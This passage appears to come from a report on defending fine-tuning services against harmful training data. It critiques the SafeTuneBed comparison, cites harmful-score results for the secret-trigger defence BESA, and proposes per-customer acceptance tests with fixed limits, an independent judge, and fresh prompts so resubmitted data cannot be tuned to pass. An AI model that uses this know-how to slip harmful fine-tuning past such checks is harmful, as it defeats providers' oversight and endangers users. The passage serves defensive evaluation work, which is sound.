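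SafeTuneBed leaves out several of the tests above. It has no over-refusal benchmark, and its published comparison measures general ability rather than accuracy on the task the customer wanted the model to learn. Lisa's general-knowledge score stayed near 46% in that comparison, but such a score can miss large losses in other skills. In *Shape it Up!*, Lisa lowered general knowledge by only about three points but cut maths accuracy from 34.95% to 16.68%. All of SafeTuneBed's harmful data comes from one collection, BeaverTails, so the comparison provides little evidence about subtly bad advice or hidden triggers.

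The comparison also uses only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat with a LoRA adapter, so it can't show whether a defence works on larger models or other model families. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that a defence's effectiveness depends heavily on the model. They tested BESA, which trains the model to refuse when it sees a secret phrase and then adds that phrase to every prompt. Its average harmful score was 6.04% on Llama-3-8B but 42.14% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.52% for plain training on Qwen2.5-7B.

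Llama-2-7B-Chat is also unusually cautious. Before any fine-tuning, it gave safe answers to 97.27% of HEx-PHI prompts in *Shape it Up!*, compared with 61.82% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Providers should therefore report how much each model's score changes from its score before fine-tuning. They should also repeat the main tests on the largest model they intend to offer.

### An acceptance test for every customer's model

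Even after a recipe has passed, the provider has to test each model made with it, including any intermediate checkpoint that the customer can deploy. The provider has to set the test's limits in advance. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than 3% of harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the model may give at most 20 harmful answers. With 100 prompts, even a model that gave none would only just pass.

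The prompts should include the customer's own format, every template the service supports and the kinds of harm the gates might miss. The provider should set separate limits for over-refusal and for accuracy on held-out examples of the customer's task. It shouldn't average these with the safety score, because a very capable model could then pass despite being unsafe. The judge should be a model that wrote none of the training answers.

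Customers who can resubmit a rejected file get more chances to pass by luck. A model exactly at the 3% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a single test, but up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The provider can count failed submissions and require a stricter result after each one. It can also draw new prompts for every test so that a customer can't tune the data to a fixed set.
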